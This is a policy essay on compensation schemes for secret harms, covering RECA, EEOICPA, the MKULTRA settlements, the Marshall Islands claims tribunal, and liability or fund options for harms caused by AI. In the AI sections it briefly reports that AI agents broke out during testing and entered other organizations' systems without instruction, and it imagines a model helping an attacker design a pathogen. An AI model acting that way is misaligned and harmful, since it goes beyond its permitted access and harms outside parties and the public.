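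Offsets stop the government from paying twice for one illness, but they can also cancel payment for a different harm. The 1995 committee on radiation experiments treated hiding a harm as a separate wrong. If a program deducts a payment for the cover-up from a payment for the cancer, the victim gets nothing for one of them. Offsets also require agencies to tell each other who has been paid, which could expose a secret payment.

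The rules for survivors vary for no obvious reason. If a downwinder has died, RECA pays the spouse or, if there is no spouse, the children, parents, grandchildren or grandparents. For someone who lived near waste, only a spouse or children can claim, and they get half the minimum if the person died before filing. Under Part E, adult children usually get nothing unless they are students under 23 or can't support themselves. After decades of secrecy, most victims' children are adults, so the Part E rule would exclude many of the families still waiting.

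None of RECA's payments rises with the cost of living. Congress set the downwinders' payment at $50,000 in 1990 and left it there until 2025. The US consumer price index averaged about 131 in 1990 and was near 330 in 2026, so the payment would have to be:

$50,000 × 330 / 131 = about $126,000

The increase to $100,000 therefore restored only about four-fifths of the original value. Uranium workers have fared worse, because they were already getting $100,000 in 1990 and would now need about $252,000 to match that value. EEOICPA's $150,000 was set in 2000 and would now have to be close to $290,000. The HAVANA Act avoids this problem by tying its payments to a government salary. Indexing is especially important in a program for secret harms, because secrecy causes delay and a fixed sum loses value while the claimant waits.

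### What three settlements bought

Some victims got money through individual settlements. The table compares two from the CIA's MKULTRA experiments with one from Porton Down, Britain's chemical warfare laboratory.

| | Olson family, 1976 | Ewen Cameron's patients, 1988 | Porton Down veterans, 2008 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total | $750,000 | $750,000 | £3 million |
| People paid | 4 | 9 | 360 |
| Average | $187,500 | About $83,000 | About £8,300 |
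| Admission | The CIA drugged Olson, which apparently helped cause his death | None | An apology, but no legal liability |
| Secrecy | None, since Congress published the terms | The government announced the sum | A minister announced the terms in Parliament |

Frank Olson, an Army biochemist, was at a meeting of scientists in November 1953 when CIA staff put LSD in his after-dinner drink, as his son Eric told Congress (Olson, 1994, in *Testimony to the Committee on Government Operations*). About a week later he died in a fall from a tenth-floor hotel window in New York. The family learned about the drug in 1975. President Ford invited them to the White House and called what had happened "inexcusable and unforgivable", according to TIME's *CIA*.

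The government's lawyers were less sympathetic. In 1953, while the drugging was still secret, officials had ruled that Olson died in the course of his work. The Justice Department planned to use that ruling as a defense if the family sued, according to a memo held by the Ford Presidential Library (1975). Another White House memo had warned that a trial might force the government to disclose highly classified information.

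The CIA and the family tentatively agreed on $1.25 million, and senators introduced a bill to pay each of the four relatives $312,000. Congress cut each payment to $187,500, Cannon (1976) told the president in *S. 3035*. In return, the family had to waive every claim arising from the death (U.S. Congress' *Private Law 94-126* (1976)). Ford (1976) said he would support raising the total to $1.25 million if Congress reconsidered the matter.

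The family got money, an apology and an official account of the drugging, while the government got a waiver and avoided a trial. But the waiver also covered claims based on facts the family didn't yet have. In 1994 a forensic team examined Olson's body and found an injury that it thought came from a blow before the fall. His sons sued in 2012, alleging murder, and a judge dismissed the case, partly because of the 1976 settlement. The murder allegation remains unproven. Still, nobody should have to waive claims based on facts the other side is hiding, so a fairer waiver would cover only claims based on what had been disclosed at the time.

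Ewen Cameron, a psychiatrist in Montreal, tried to reprogram his patients' behavior by keeping them asleep with drugs for weeks, giving them LSD, and using electroshock at up to 75 times the usual intensity. A CIA front organization gave him $60,000, according to Los Angeles Times' *The Nation* (1988). Nine patients sued in 1980 and settled eight years later, shortly before trial. Most of them were still alive to receive the money, and the CIA avoided a judgment. In 1992 Canada, which had also funded Cameron, offered C$100,000 to patients whom he had reduced to a childlike state. It paid 77 people and turned away many others whose treatment it considered less severe.

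The British veterans got much less each. Some said they had volunteered for tests at Porton Down believing the research was about the common cold. In 2008 the government apologized to those who might have been affected and accepted that the trials might have put lives or health at risk. The government avoided defending hundreds of claims, many about events half a century old. The apology may have mattered more than the £8,300 to men who had been disbelieved for years.

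Sums agreed this way depend heavily on publicity and bargaining power. In 1979 the US government agreed to support a bill paying $1.7 million to James Thornwell, a former soldier to whom the Army had secretly given LSD in France (NZPA-Reuter's *Govt to pay $1.7M for doping soldier with LSD*). Congress later cut this to $625,000, still more than three times what each of the Olsons received.

### The Marshall Islands, where the money ran out

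The United States conducted 67 nuclear tests in the Marshall Islands between 1946 and 1958, while it administered the islands for the United Nations. In 1986 it gave the new Marshallese government $150 million in "full and final settlement" of all claims. The agreement ended the islanders' lawsuits in American courts and set up a Nuclear Claims Tribunal to award compensation instead.

The tribunal copied RECA's use of presumptions. A claimant had to show they had lived in the islands during the tests and had a listed disease. The Congressional Research Service's *Republic of the Marshall Islands Changed Circumstances Petition to Congress* describes how the list grew from 25 conditions to 35, some of which RECA doesn't cover. The payment depended on the disease, from $12,500 for fallout burns to $125,000 for leukemia. Tying the amount to the disease is a useful compromise between a flat sum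 and an individual assessment, because it reflects severity and needs only a diagnosis.

The weakness was the funding. The planners expected the $150 million fund to earn 12%, or $18 million, a year, so that it could pay out $270 million over 15 years without shrinking. They set aside just $45.75 million of that for the tribunal's awards. By the tribunal's account, the fund earned about $160 million, and payments reduced the original sum. GAO's *Marshall Islands* (1992) had warned that awards could still be partly unpaid in 2001.

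The tribunal rationed the money by paying each award in instalments. By the end of 2004 it had awarded $87.4 million to 1,917 people for personal injuries and had paid $71.7 million. More than 40% of these people had died before receiving the full amount. RNZ reported that the initial payment had fallen to 5% of each award by the time the tribunal halted payments, when the fund held just over $100,000.

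Property owners did far worse. The tribunal awarded $949 million for Bikini and Enewetak, the two test atolls, but had paid only $3.9 million of it by 2005, or about 41 cents for every $100. It later awarded more than $307 million to the people of Utrik, who had been exposed to fallout, when it had almost nothing left to pay them (RNZ's *Nuclear Claims Tribunal awards compensation to Marshalls atoll*). The money ran out in mid-2009, leaving $23 million in injury awards and $2.2 billion in property awards unpaid, according to BenarNews' *UN report highlights scars of US nuclear testing in Marshall Islands*.

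The United States had some grounds for disputing the property awards. The Congressional Research Service thought the tribunal's method was reasonable but its figures for lost land were probably too high, partly because it relied on inflated rents. Doubts about the land figures can't explain the unpaid injury awards, which totaled only $15.7 million in 2005. An outside review led by Richard Thornburgh, a former US attorney general, had found the tribunal reasonably independent and its procedures much like those of American courts.

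Secrecy made the bargain worse for the islanders. The US government kept the yields of 66 of the 67 tests classified until the early 1990s, after the islanders had settled. The islands' experts then argued that fallout had reached many more atolls than the four the settlement recognized. The agreement let the islands ask for more money if they discovered new damage that made it "manifestly inadequate". They asked in 2000, and the State Department rejected the request in 2004. *Addressing the challenges and barriers to the full realization and enjoyment* (2024), a report by the UN human rights office, notes that the clause never obliged Congress to pay and that Congress hadn't acted.

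In October 2026 the Marshall Islands' delegation told the UN Human Rights Council that those responsible still insist the matter is settled (Tamil Guardian, *Marshall Islands still waiting for justice 80 years after US nuclear tests*, 2026). The US government says it has spent about $850 million on the affected communities, including payments before the settlement.

RECA nearly ran into the same trouble. Congress gave it $11 million for 2001, but approved claims that year cost $108 million. Congress added money and then made the funding largely automatic, so paying approved claims no longer depended on a yearly vote. The Marshallese tribunal had no such automatic funding from the US Treasury. Before making its first award, a body that decides claims needs either a guaranteed source of money or a published rule for sharing a shortfall. For AI harms, that money might come from a fund financed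 by developers.

### When a payment gives the secret away

A payment can reveal a secret even if nobody explains it. If a program began covering beryllium disease at one laboratory, anyone who read its list of covered diseases could infer that the laboratory worked with beryllium. The Labor Department publishes a database of toxic substances at nuclear weapons sites to help workers prove claims, but a similar database would be dangerous for a site whose materials are secret.

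A map of eligible areas can also reveal a secret. RECA's list of zip codes for people near waste does no harm because everybody knows where the plants were, but a list of eligible streets around an undisclosed laboratory would reveal its location. Who gets paid can reveal a secret too. If thirty people who once shared an office all received $150,000 in the same month, a foreign intelligence service would want to know what the office did. With AI, hackers could infer from a developer's payment to a water company that the company's systems had a weakness.

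Broad categories make such inferences harder. A program can list the same diseases for every site and draw its boundary around a county instead of a street. Broader categories cost more if they include people who weren't harmed. Hiding 50 victims among 450 other recipients at $100,000 each would cost an extra $45 million. Adding the 50 to an existing program that pays thousands of people for similar illnesses would be much cheaper, because the other recipients are due the money anyway.

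Pooled budgets hide the total for any one incident. The US Treasury has a standing fund that pays many court judgments and settlements against the government, so an agency doesn't need a budget line for them. But the Treasury publishes many of these payments with the agency's name and the amount, which might be enough to identify a secret case. A program could publish only yearly totals for large groups of payments and give the details to auditors with security clearances.

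An unexplained payment reveals the least, but it is also the least useful to the victim, whose doctor still won't know what to look for and whose family won't know that its suspicions were right. It may also start rumors. The payer should at least acknowledge the injury privately, and a cleared official should keep the full reason on file so that the victim can have it once disclosure is no longer dangerous.

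### Paying inventors for the secrecy itself

Compensation programs usually pay for an injury that secrecy has made hard to prove, but the American Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 provides payment for loss that secrecy itself causes. Under the Act, a defense agency can have the Patent Office withhold a patent and issue a secrecy order if publishing the invention would endanger national security. The inventor may not disclose the invention, and so can't sell it openly. About 6,000 of these orders are in force.

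The inventor can claim compensation from the agency for damage caused by the order and for any use the government makes of the invention. If they can't agree on a sum, the agency may pay up to 75% of what it considers fair, and the inventor can sue for the rest. This is a good rule for any secret harm because the claimant can get most of the undisputed money without giving up the right to sue for more.

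Few inventors have received compensation. A House committee that examined the system in 1980 found about thirty claims since 1945, and a minority of these had led to payment. The Patent Office's yearly figures cover secrecy orders but not compensation, so there is no reliable recent success rate for claims. Bloomberg reported in 2016 that the Air Force had paid $63,000 to settle with the engineer Budimir Damnjanovic and his wife over a way to protect aircraft from heat-seeking missiles.

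The main obstacle to payment is that an inventor has to prove an actual loss, and judges have refused to guess what an invention might have earned. But the secrecy order stops the inventor from looking for the buyers whose offers would prove its value. A fixed minimum payment for each year of an order would remove the need for this proof, though it would also compensate some inventors whose inventions were worthless.

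### Confidentiality clauses

A settlement often includes a confidentiality clause, in which the victim promises not to discuss some or all of it. The clause can protect the victim's medical history or keep a dangerous method from spreading. It can also protect the payer by hiding the amount from other claimants, or by keeping everyone from learning that the payer was at fault.

In 2017 Canada paid C$100,000 to Alison Steel, whose mother had been one of Cameron's patients. The agreement forbade her to discuss the settlement, but CBC reported it within months. The experiments had been public knowledge for decades, so the clause can't have protected a dangerous secret. Its most likely effect was to keep other families from learning that the government would pay a patient's child.

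Silence does more damage when the fault can recur. Suppose an AI developer's agents break into five hospitals, and the developer settles with each on condition that it tells nobody. Each hospital may think it was the only one, and a sixth gets no warning. A regulator that saw all five agreements would recognize the pattern. Silence can also keep a person from getting treatment or defending himself, as when an oath kept Bruce Taylor from explaining his flashbacks to the Army.

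Some rules already limit confidentiality clauses. The US Justice Department's policy is to accept confidential settlements in civil cases only in rare circumstances. Florida won't enforce an agreement that conceals a public hazard. Florida's rule could backfire if applied carelessly to AI, because a settlement might contain instructions that are themselves a hazard.

A confidentiality clause for a secret harm should list the facts that are dangerous to disclose and leave the victim free to talk about the rest, including the injury and who caused it. It should always let the victim tell everything to a cleared doctor or lawyer and to the regulator. The amount of the payment can stay private if the victim wants it to. If the payer insists on hiding more, it should have to convince an outside reviewer that publication would endanger someone.

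## Keeping claims moving and the program alive

Secrecy delays compensation before anyone can file a claim. After that, a claim can stall because an office falls behind, a fund runs out of money or a law expires, all of which have happened to RECA.

### From exposure to first payment

| | Downwinders | Weapons workers |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure began | January 1951, with the first Nevada test | 1940s |
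| First compensation law | October 1990 | October 2000 |
| Major expansion | July 2025 | October 2004 |

Downwinders waited 39 years for a law, and the earliest weapons workers waited more than half a century. Both laws left many people out. In 2000 Congress agreed to pay for cancers caused by radiation and for two lung diseases, but it gave workers poisoned by other substances only the Energy Department's help in applying to state programs. Four years later, Congress replaced that help with direct payments. The downwinders whom RECA first left out waited almost 35 more years.

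Officials also need regulations before they can pay anyone. The U.S. Congress gave the Justice Department 180 days to write the first regulations for RECA, but the department took about 18 months. The weapons workers' program started faster. According to Hanauer, the Labor Department received its first claim on 31 July 2001, nine months after the law passed.

After the 2025 expansion, the Justice Department saved time by using its old regulations where it could. By late November it had received 4,900 new claims and approved 691, according to the Department of Justice's *AWARDS TO DATE 11/28/2025* (2025). In October 2026 it was still writing regulations for the changes the U.S. Congress had made 15 months earlier.

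Claimants couldn't file online until late January 2026, when the Department of Justice opened a portal, according to ExchangeMonitor's *Sen. Hawley praises online portal for RECA claims* (2026). People filed about 66 claims a day in the two months before then, judging by the department's *AWARDS TO DATE 01/26/2026* (2026), and about 163 a day in the following month. The portal probably explains part of the increase.

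### RECA's interruptions

When RECA's fund ran short around 2000, people who had won their claims received letters promising payment later. Congress then provided automatic funding starting in 2002, with a cap that fell from $172 million that year to $65 million by 2005. Congress set no cap for later years.

The next interruption came when the program's legal authority ran out. In March 2024 the Senate passed a bill to extend and expand RECA, but the House never voted on it. The program closed to new claims on 10 June and stayed closed for almost 13 months. Officials kept working on claims they already had, but the department's policy was to return claims postmarked after 10 June and explain by letter that the law barred it from reviewing them.

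*A New RECA Countdown Has Begun* (Lerew, 2026) describes how the RECA program reopened. Senator Josh Hawley of Missouri refused to vote for a major tax and spending bill in July 2025 unless it included the RECA amendments. Congress included them but set a deadline of 31 December 2027 for claims. The fund and the Attorney General's duty to decide claims both end a year later.

The extra year may be too short. If someone files on the last day and officials take the full 12 months the act allows, the fund will close before the payment is due, and a claimant they refuse will have no time to appeal.

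A similar problem arose in 2022, when the U.S. Congress extended RECA for two years and set the fund to end on the last day for filing. The Justice Department said it would pay every valid claim filed on time, reasoning that its duty to decide and pay claims required the fund to stay open. It could do the same now, but the argument may be weaker because Congress has allowed a specific extra year. Claimants would be safer if Congress amended the act.

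### Automatic approval after 12 months

The Justice Department has 12 months to decide a RECA claim, not counting time spent waiting for documents it has requested. According to the Congressional Research Service, a complete application is approved automatically if the department misses that deadline. The department has six weeks to pay a claim once it is approved.

The act's wording is less clear. It counts the 12 months from receipt of "such request", and the request in the preceding sentence is a claimant's request for review of a refusal. Read literally, the rule protects only people who appeal. The Congressional Research Service's reading fits better with the 12-month limit on first decisions, but a claimant can't be sure of it until the department or a court confirms it.

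There is no public evidence that the rule has taken effect for the new claims. By 28 November 2026, the 4,209 claims pending a year earlier were all more than 12 months old, although requests for documents may have stopped the clock on some. The department's published counts don't separate automatic approvals from ordinary ones. The department may not have needed automatic approvals, because it generally takes claims in the order they arrive, according to *What Happens if You Miss the RECA Filing Deadline?* (Lerew, 2026). By 17 November it had approved over 14,000 claims (Department of Justice, *Justice Department Surpasses $1B In Awards Under Reauthorized Radiation Exposure Compensation Act*, 2026), far more than were then a year old.

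The rule will matter much more in 2027. The Department of Justice had received 29,748 new claims by 7 May 2026, according to its *AWARDS TO DATE 05/07/2026* (2026). If it continues at its autumn pace of about 54 approvals a day, it will have decided about 23,200 of them by 7 May 2027. About 6,500 claims would then have waited more than a year for a decision, minus any for which the clock had stopped.

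The department could pay those claims without finishing its checks, or it could pause the deadline by asking for more documents. Claims from people who lived near waste are even harder to process, because the act also requires the Attorney General to certify that the claimant's identity is genuine.

Automatic approval is still a good rule for secret harms. Without it, an agency can defeat a claim by never answering a request for a secret file. But the deadline should pause only for papers that the claimant can obtain, never because another agency is slow to release its records.

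### How long the backlog would take to clear

The table covers claims filed since the 2025 expansion. It uses the Justice Department's counts and, for August, figures from the Congressional Research Service.

| Period | Filed per day | Approved per day | Waiting at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28 November 2025 to 25 February 2026 | 99 | 14 | 11,805 |
| 25 February to 7 May | 226 | 32 | 25,566 |
| 7 May to 24 August | 191 | 48 | About 41,000 |
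| 24 August to 17 November | About 193 | About 54 | About 53,000 |

Officials are processing claims considerably faster, but people still file more than three claims for each one approved. The queue grew by about 3,000 claims in the four weeks after WBAP's *Nearly 50,000 Nuclear Exposure Claims Pending As DOJ Approves $859M* (2026) described it on 20 October.

On 25 February the Department of Justice had counted 13,705 new claims and 1,900 approvals. By 17 November the totals were over 67,000 and over 14,000, so it had approved an average of about 46 claims a day. At that rate, the claims already waiting would take a little over three years. The autumn pace gives a somewhat better result:

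53,000 / 54 = about 980 days, or 2.7 years

The department would finish in July 2029, about seven months after the fund closes. This assumes that nobody else files, the pace stays the same, and officials continue to refuse almost nobody.

The first assumption is wrong. If people keep filing 193 claims a day until the deadline, they will add about 79,000, making 132,000 in all. Officials would have to decide about 170 a day, three times their autumn pace, to get through them all by the end of 2028. These figures will be lower if most eligible people have already filed, and higher if there is a rush before the deadline.

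Congress guaranteed the money for payments but not for the staff who examine claims. The act bars the department from using the fund for running costs and requires the Attorney General to use existing resources. A program with unlimited money for awards can therefore still be slow to pay them. It would be better to fund the staff automatically too, in proportion to the number of claims waiting.

### The advisory board's suspension

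The weapons workers' program, EEOICPA, has no expiry date, but part of it stopped in 2025. On 27 January the Department of Health and Human Services suspended the Advisory Board on Radiation and Worker Health, which reviews petitions to add groups of workers to the Special Exposure Cohort. Volcovici reported for Reuters that eight petitions stalled and that advocates had planned to file three more. Each represented claims from thousands of workers. A government spokesperson blamed "outstanding administrative requirements".

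During the suspension, NIOSH could still estimate doses and members of existing classes could still claim, because individual claims don't need the board's approval. Brad Clawson, a board member, therefore overstated the effect when he said the suspension "effectively stops the entire compensation process". But the suspension did block workers whose only hope of compensation was a new class. Steve Hicks, who had worked at the Y-12 weapons plant in Tennessee for 34 years, was preparing a petition for thousands of former colleagues, some of whom were too ill to wait.

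The White House restored the board on 30 September 2025, the day its authority was due to expire, and extended it until at least 30 September 2027, as Volcovici reported. By 18 December it was meeting with a quorum, according to the Advisory Board on Radiation and Worker Health's *162nd Meeting Minutes* (2025). But NIOSH had no new petition evaluations ready, its presentations needed extra layers of approval, and the health department still had to approve the board's 2026 meeting dates. Meanwhile, individual claims were moving. In the last three months of 2025, the Labor Department received 3,330 claims and NIOSH returned 901 finished cases.

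By 7 August 2026, EEOICPA had paid $33.0 billion in compensation and medical bills. It had received 376,713 applications concerning 155,150 workers, since one worker's illness can lead to several applications. Twenty-five years after the first claim, it was still receiving about 261 new claims a week.

### Safeguards against delay

| Safeguard | RECA | EEOICPA |
|---|---|---|
| Permanent authority | No | Yes, except for the advisory board |
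| Automatic funding | For payments, but not staff | For payments |
| Decision deadline | 12 months, probably followed by automatic approval | A five-month target for dose estimates |
| Ombudsman | No | Yes |
| Medical care while waiting | None, though eight federally funded clinics offer cancer screening | None, but an accepted claim covers care back to the filing date |
| If the claimant dies waiting | Listed relatives can receive the money | Listed relatives can, but Part E usually excludes adult children |

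An ombudsman takes complaints from claimants and reports on them to Congress, but can't overturn a decision. In a program for secret harms, the ombudsman should have a security clearance, because a claimant may not be able to tell whether the claim is stalled because of a secret file or because someone forgot about it.

Neither program pays for a claimant's cancer treatment while officials decide the claim. A program could start paying once a claimant proves the diagnosis and provides some evidence of exposure. It would pay for treating some people whose claims it later refused, but backdated coverage is little use to a patient who can't afford treatment now.

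The rules on survivors can also reward delay. RECA pays nothing if a downwinder dies before payment and none of the relatives it lists is alive. If the money went to the person's estate instead, the program would not save money by being slow.

Deadlines for a first decision don't help much if the payer can keep appealing. In 2018 Washington State told its agencies to presume that work at Hanford, a former plutonium plant, had caused certain cancers and lung diseases. *Nuclear Weapons Waste Made Workers Sick* (Giordano and Block, 2026) reports that the Energy Department has since spent nearly $12 million opposing workers' claims. It appealed one claim more than 20 times. The claimant, Lonnie Rouse, had worked at Hanford for almost 20 years and now needs round-the-clock care. The department hasn't recommended approving any of the 102 new claims since 2023.

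Some of those claims may be weak, and a payer needs a way to correct mistakes. Giving the payer one appeal, with payments continuing until it is decided, would provide this without letting the payer outlast a sick person.

### The case for sunsets and caps

A sunset is the date on which a program's authority ends unless legislators renew it. The main argument for one is cost. Lerew writes that some estimates for the expanded RECA reached tens of billions of dollars, and that Congress set an early deadline to win a majority. Without that deadline, New Mexico's downwinders might still have no compensation.

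Sunsets also make legislators reconsider a program. After RECA expired in 2024, its supporters won a larger program that paid downwinders twice as much. A deadline can prompt people to file while they still have their papers, and a cap limits what taxpayers will owe.

But a sunset saves money partly by excluding people with valid claims. The youngest downwinders will be 65 when RECA closes, an age when cancer is becoming more common. A woman diagnosed in December 2027 could receive $100,000 if she filed quickly, while a neighbor with the same history diagnosed in January 2028 would get nothing.

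A short filing period is also hardest on people who hear about the program late. By 16 January 2026, only 211 uranium workers had filed new claims, compared with 5,317 people who had lived near waste. Lerew had expected thousands of uranium workers to file and attributes the difference partly to heavy news coverage in Missouri. By late August, about 1,500 uranium workers had filed. If the harm were secret, even more people would hear about the program late.

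Supporters are already trying to extend RECA. *A Major New RECA Expansion Bill Is Here* (Obee, 2026) reports that James Moylan, Guam's delegate in Congress, introduced his reauthorization bill in August. The Navajo Department of Health has a program that helps people submit claims before the deadline, according to Native News Online.

Legislators could get most of the benefits of a sunset clause by requiring a public review every five years while the program continued. If costs passed a set limit, legislators would have to vote, but officials would keep paying approved claims until the vote. Each person's filing period should start with the diagnosis or the official notice of exposure, whichever comes later.

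## Choosing between liability law, an industry fund and a state program for AI

RECA and EEOICPA pay people from the US Treasury because the government ran the nuclear tests and the weapons plants. Private companies develop most advanced AI, so legislators have to decide who should pay for the harm it does. Victims could sue the developer, claim from a fund that developers pay into, or claim from the state. The choice matters most when the key evidence is dangerous to disclose, because a court normally has to examine the evidence before it awards anything, while a fund or a state program can set conditions that claimants can meet without producing it.

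### Europe's new liability rules

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) replaces a product liability law from 1985 and treats software, including AI systems, as a product. It covers products that go on the market from 9 December 2026. Claimants have to prove that the software was defective, meaning less safe than the public is entitled to expect, and that the defect injured them, but they don't have to prove that the developer was careless. A developer that designs software capable of unexpected behavior remains liable for the harm that behavior causes.

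A claimant who shows that a claim is plausible can ask the court to order the developer to hand over relevant evidence. The court must limit the order to what is necessary and proportionate. It can protect trade secrets by letting only a few people read the documents or attend the hearing, or by releasing redacted copies.

The directive also tells courts to presume some facts unless the developer disproves them:

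- The product was defective if the developer doesn't disclose evidence as required, if the product broke a mandatory safety rule (such as a duty to keep logs), or if it obviously malfunctioned.
- The defect caused the damage if the product was defective and such defects typically cause damage of that kind.
- Either fact, or both, if proof would be excessively difficult even after disclosure and the claimant shows that the fact is likely. A claimant who would otherwise have to explain the inner workings of an AI system could qualify.

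Suppose a woman in Lyon falls ill from a pathogen that an attacker designed with a commercial AI model. The best evidence is the attacker's conversation with the model, which is too dangerous to publish. Her case could go three ways:

1. The judge lets a few people read the conversation in private, and the case continues.
2. The judge orders the developer to disclose it and the developer refuses. The court then presumes that the model was defective.
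3. The judge decides that disclosing it would be too dangerous to be proportionate. The developer hasn't disobeyed an order, so the woman gets no presumption from its silence. She has to argue that proof is excessively difficult.

The second outcome suits a secret harm well, because the developer can keep the conversation private but may have to pay for doing so. The third is the weakest, because the directive's main example of excessive difficulty is technical and scientific complexity. A court could probably accept danger as another example, but none has yet had the chance to decide.

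The developer couldn't reduce its liability by blaming the attacker, but it might argue that the harm came from information, which the directive doesn't count as a product. The model is clearly software, but its answer to the attacker may be more like the contents of a book.

### What the directive leaves out

The directive would have done little for the victims of the 2026 break-ins by AI agents, even if it had applied at the time. Only individuals can claim under it, so Hugging Face and the Wikimedia Foundation could not have. The directive also excludes privacy violations, damage to data used for work, and purely financial losses. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) notes that JPMorgan leaves customers to bear the losses its AI agent causes, and that the directive wouldn't cover these losses.

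A developer can also escape liability by proving that it never put the product on the market or into service. The agents broke out during tests, so a developer could use this defense if it had not yet released the model. It can also argue that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, although countries may remove that defense.

The time limits are somewhat better for victims of secret harms. Claimants have three years to sue from when they know, or should know, about the damage, the defect and the company responsible. But the right to compensation ends ten years after the product went on the market, or 25 years if the injury was slow to appear. The longer limit doesn't apply when only the cause was hidden, so someone who fell ill at once but learned the cause eleven years later would get nothing.

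EU countries must write the Product Liability Directive into national law by 9 December 2026. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) found in late summer 2026 that only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had done so. Twelve countries had drafts, with Germany, Slovakia and the Netherlands furthest along. Seven had taken first steps, and Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain had made no known progress. If a country misses the deadline, claimants generally can't enforce the directive against a private company, but they can ask a court to interpret existing law in line with it or sue their government for being late.

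Older AI models stay under the old rules, but Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) points out that a substantial modification may bring an older product under the new ones. Developers replace their models so often that the share of models in use under the old rules should shrink quickly.

### The directive that Europe withdrew

In 2022 the European Commission proposed a second law, the AI Liability Directive, to cover claims that a developer or user of AI was at fault. It would have let courts order disclosure about high-risk AI systems and, in some cases, presume that the fault had caused the harm. Organizations could have brought claims under it too. The Commission withdrew it in 2025 as part of a drive to simplify EU law.

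Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for a new liability law in October 2026 (Stanciuc, 2026, *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*). Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, wants the law to cover testing and development, which would close the gap that the break-ins exposed. Arba Kokalari, a center-right Swedish member, replied that the AI Act already provides a full set of rules, but the Act offers victims no compensation.

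### American proposals

Americans harmed by AI have to rely mainly on state law, and courts haven't settled when an AI model counts as a product. Members of Congress proposed several changes in late 2026, none of which is law:

- Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy introduced a bill that would make developers and operators of AI agents liable for hacking, under both civil and criminal law (Graham (2026), in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*).
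- Representative Lori Trahan drafted the CLAIM Act to make it easier for third parties to sue developers (Wu (2026), in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*).
- Senate negotiators drafted a duty of care for AI companies that would also override state AI laws (Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*).
- The draft SAFE AI Act would make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties (Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*).

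The SAFE AI Act fits the break-ins best, because nobody at OpenAI or Anthropic had told the agents to enter other organizations' systems. It may fit a deliberate attack poorly, because if an attacker asks a model for a pathogen and gets one, the developer could say that the model did what its user intended. The draft has one Republican sponsor, and most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

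The Trump administration also favors using liability to make AI safer. Eastland (2026), in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*, expects this to lead to disputes over who pays. These disputes could be long because one company may train a model, another may build an agent with it, and a third may run the agent. A victim shouldn't have to wait while they argue. The EU directive lets an injured person recover the full amount from any liable company, which can then seek a share from the others.

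### When the government intervenes in a private lawsuit

The state secrets privilege, which lets the US government keep evidence out of court, can end a suit against a private company. In 1987 Iraqi missiles hit the American frigate *Stark* and killed 37 sailors. Families sued General Dynamics and other contractors, alleging defects in the ship's defenses. The government was not a defendant but intervened to claim the privilege. In 1991 and 1992, two federal appeals courts upheld the dismissal of the families' cases because trying them would have required military secrets.

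A later case is especially relevant to AI because the federal appeals court that decided it covers California, where OpenAI and Anthropic are based. Five men alleged that Jeppesen Dataplan, a Boeing subsidiary, had helped the CIA fly them to places where they were tortured. In 2010 the court dismissed the case by six votes to five because any trial would risk revealing secrets. It added that the government could still compensate the men itself.

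A government contract alone wouldn't protect an AI developer from lawsuits. Someone injured by a public chatbot could probably sue its developer without needing evidence about the developer's classified work. But if a classified version of the model misidentified someone as a target, the government could claim the state secrets privilege, and the court might dismiss the case.

Contractors also have a defense of their own. Under *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988), a company that builds military equipment can avoid liability for its design if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment met them, and the company warned the government about dangers that only the company knew of. Courts would have to decide how this applies to a model whose behavior nobody specified precisely. A developer might win, and if the government is also immune, the victim would have no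 claim against either.

### How the vaccine program works

In the 1980s lawsuits were driving vaccine makers out of the US market. Congress responded in 1986 with the National Vaccine Injury Compensation Program, which pays people injured by listed vaccines whether or not the manufacturer was at fault. The money comes from a tax of 75 cents for each disease that a dose protects against, so the tax on a dose of the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine is $2.25.

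An injured person has to use the program before suing the manufacturer. They file a claim against the government in a special court, where a judicial officer called a special master decides it. If they developed a listed injury within a listed time, the law presumes the vaccine caused it. Otherwise they have to prove that it probably did. The program pays up to $250,000 for pain and suffering and up to $250,000 for a death, with no fixed cap on medical care or lost earnings. It usually pays the claimant's lawyer too, even if the claim fails. People who reject the decision can sue the manufacturer, but the Supreme Court ruled in 2011 that they can't argue the vaccine's design was defective.

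By early 2025 the program had paid over $5 billion to about 12,000 people, nearly half of those whose claims it had decided. The law gives special masters 240 days to decide a claim, but GAO found in 2014 that most claims filed since 1999 had taken more than a year. Many claimants had injuries that weren't on the list, so they had to argue about causation.

The manufacturer isn't a party to these claims. People can usually prove what happened from their own medical records, without the company's documents. An AI fund could work this way when a diagnosis and a few simple facts are enough to prove a claim, but the process wouldn't reveal what the developer had known.

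### How nuclear accident insurance works

The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 deals with rarer and larger losses. It requires the operators of American nuclear power plants to pay for an accident in two stages:

1. Each site has private insurance, which has been $500 million since 2024.
2. If the damage is greater, every operator in the country contributes up to about $166 million for each of its reactors, in yearly installments.

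Together these came to about $16 billion in 2024. The operators owe nothing beyond that, and Congress has promised only to consider what else to do for the victims. For the most serious accidents, the act also makes companies give up some of their legal defenses.

The second stage has never been needed. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, insurers quickly gave evacuated families money for living expenses, and they eventually spent about $71 million on claims and legal costs. But about 2,000 people who said the accident had made them ill lost in court in 1996 because they couldn't prove that radiation was the cause. Insurance guarantees that money is available, but it doesn't help people who can't prove what caused their harm.

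The American maximum of $16 billion would not be enough for the worst accidents either. Japan did not cap what the owner of the Fukushima plant owed after the 2011 disaster. The company has paid more than ¥10 trillion, several times the American maximum, and could do so only because the state lent it money and took control of it. Victims bear any losses above a cap, but without one the state may have to rescue the company.

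### Proposals for an AI fund

In *The AI Liability Puzzle and A Fund-Based Work-Around*, Erdélyi and Erdélyi (2020) proposed guarantee schemes for AI, modeled partly on those that protect bank customers. They reasoned that courts usually limit liability to foreseeable harm, but some AI systems behave in ways nobody could foresee. The schemes would pay when a lawsuit had little or uncertain chance of success because the harm was unforeseeable or the case was too expensive or complex. The industry would provide at least part of the money. The schemes would supplement liability, so people with ordinary claims would still sue.

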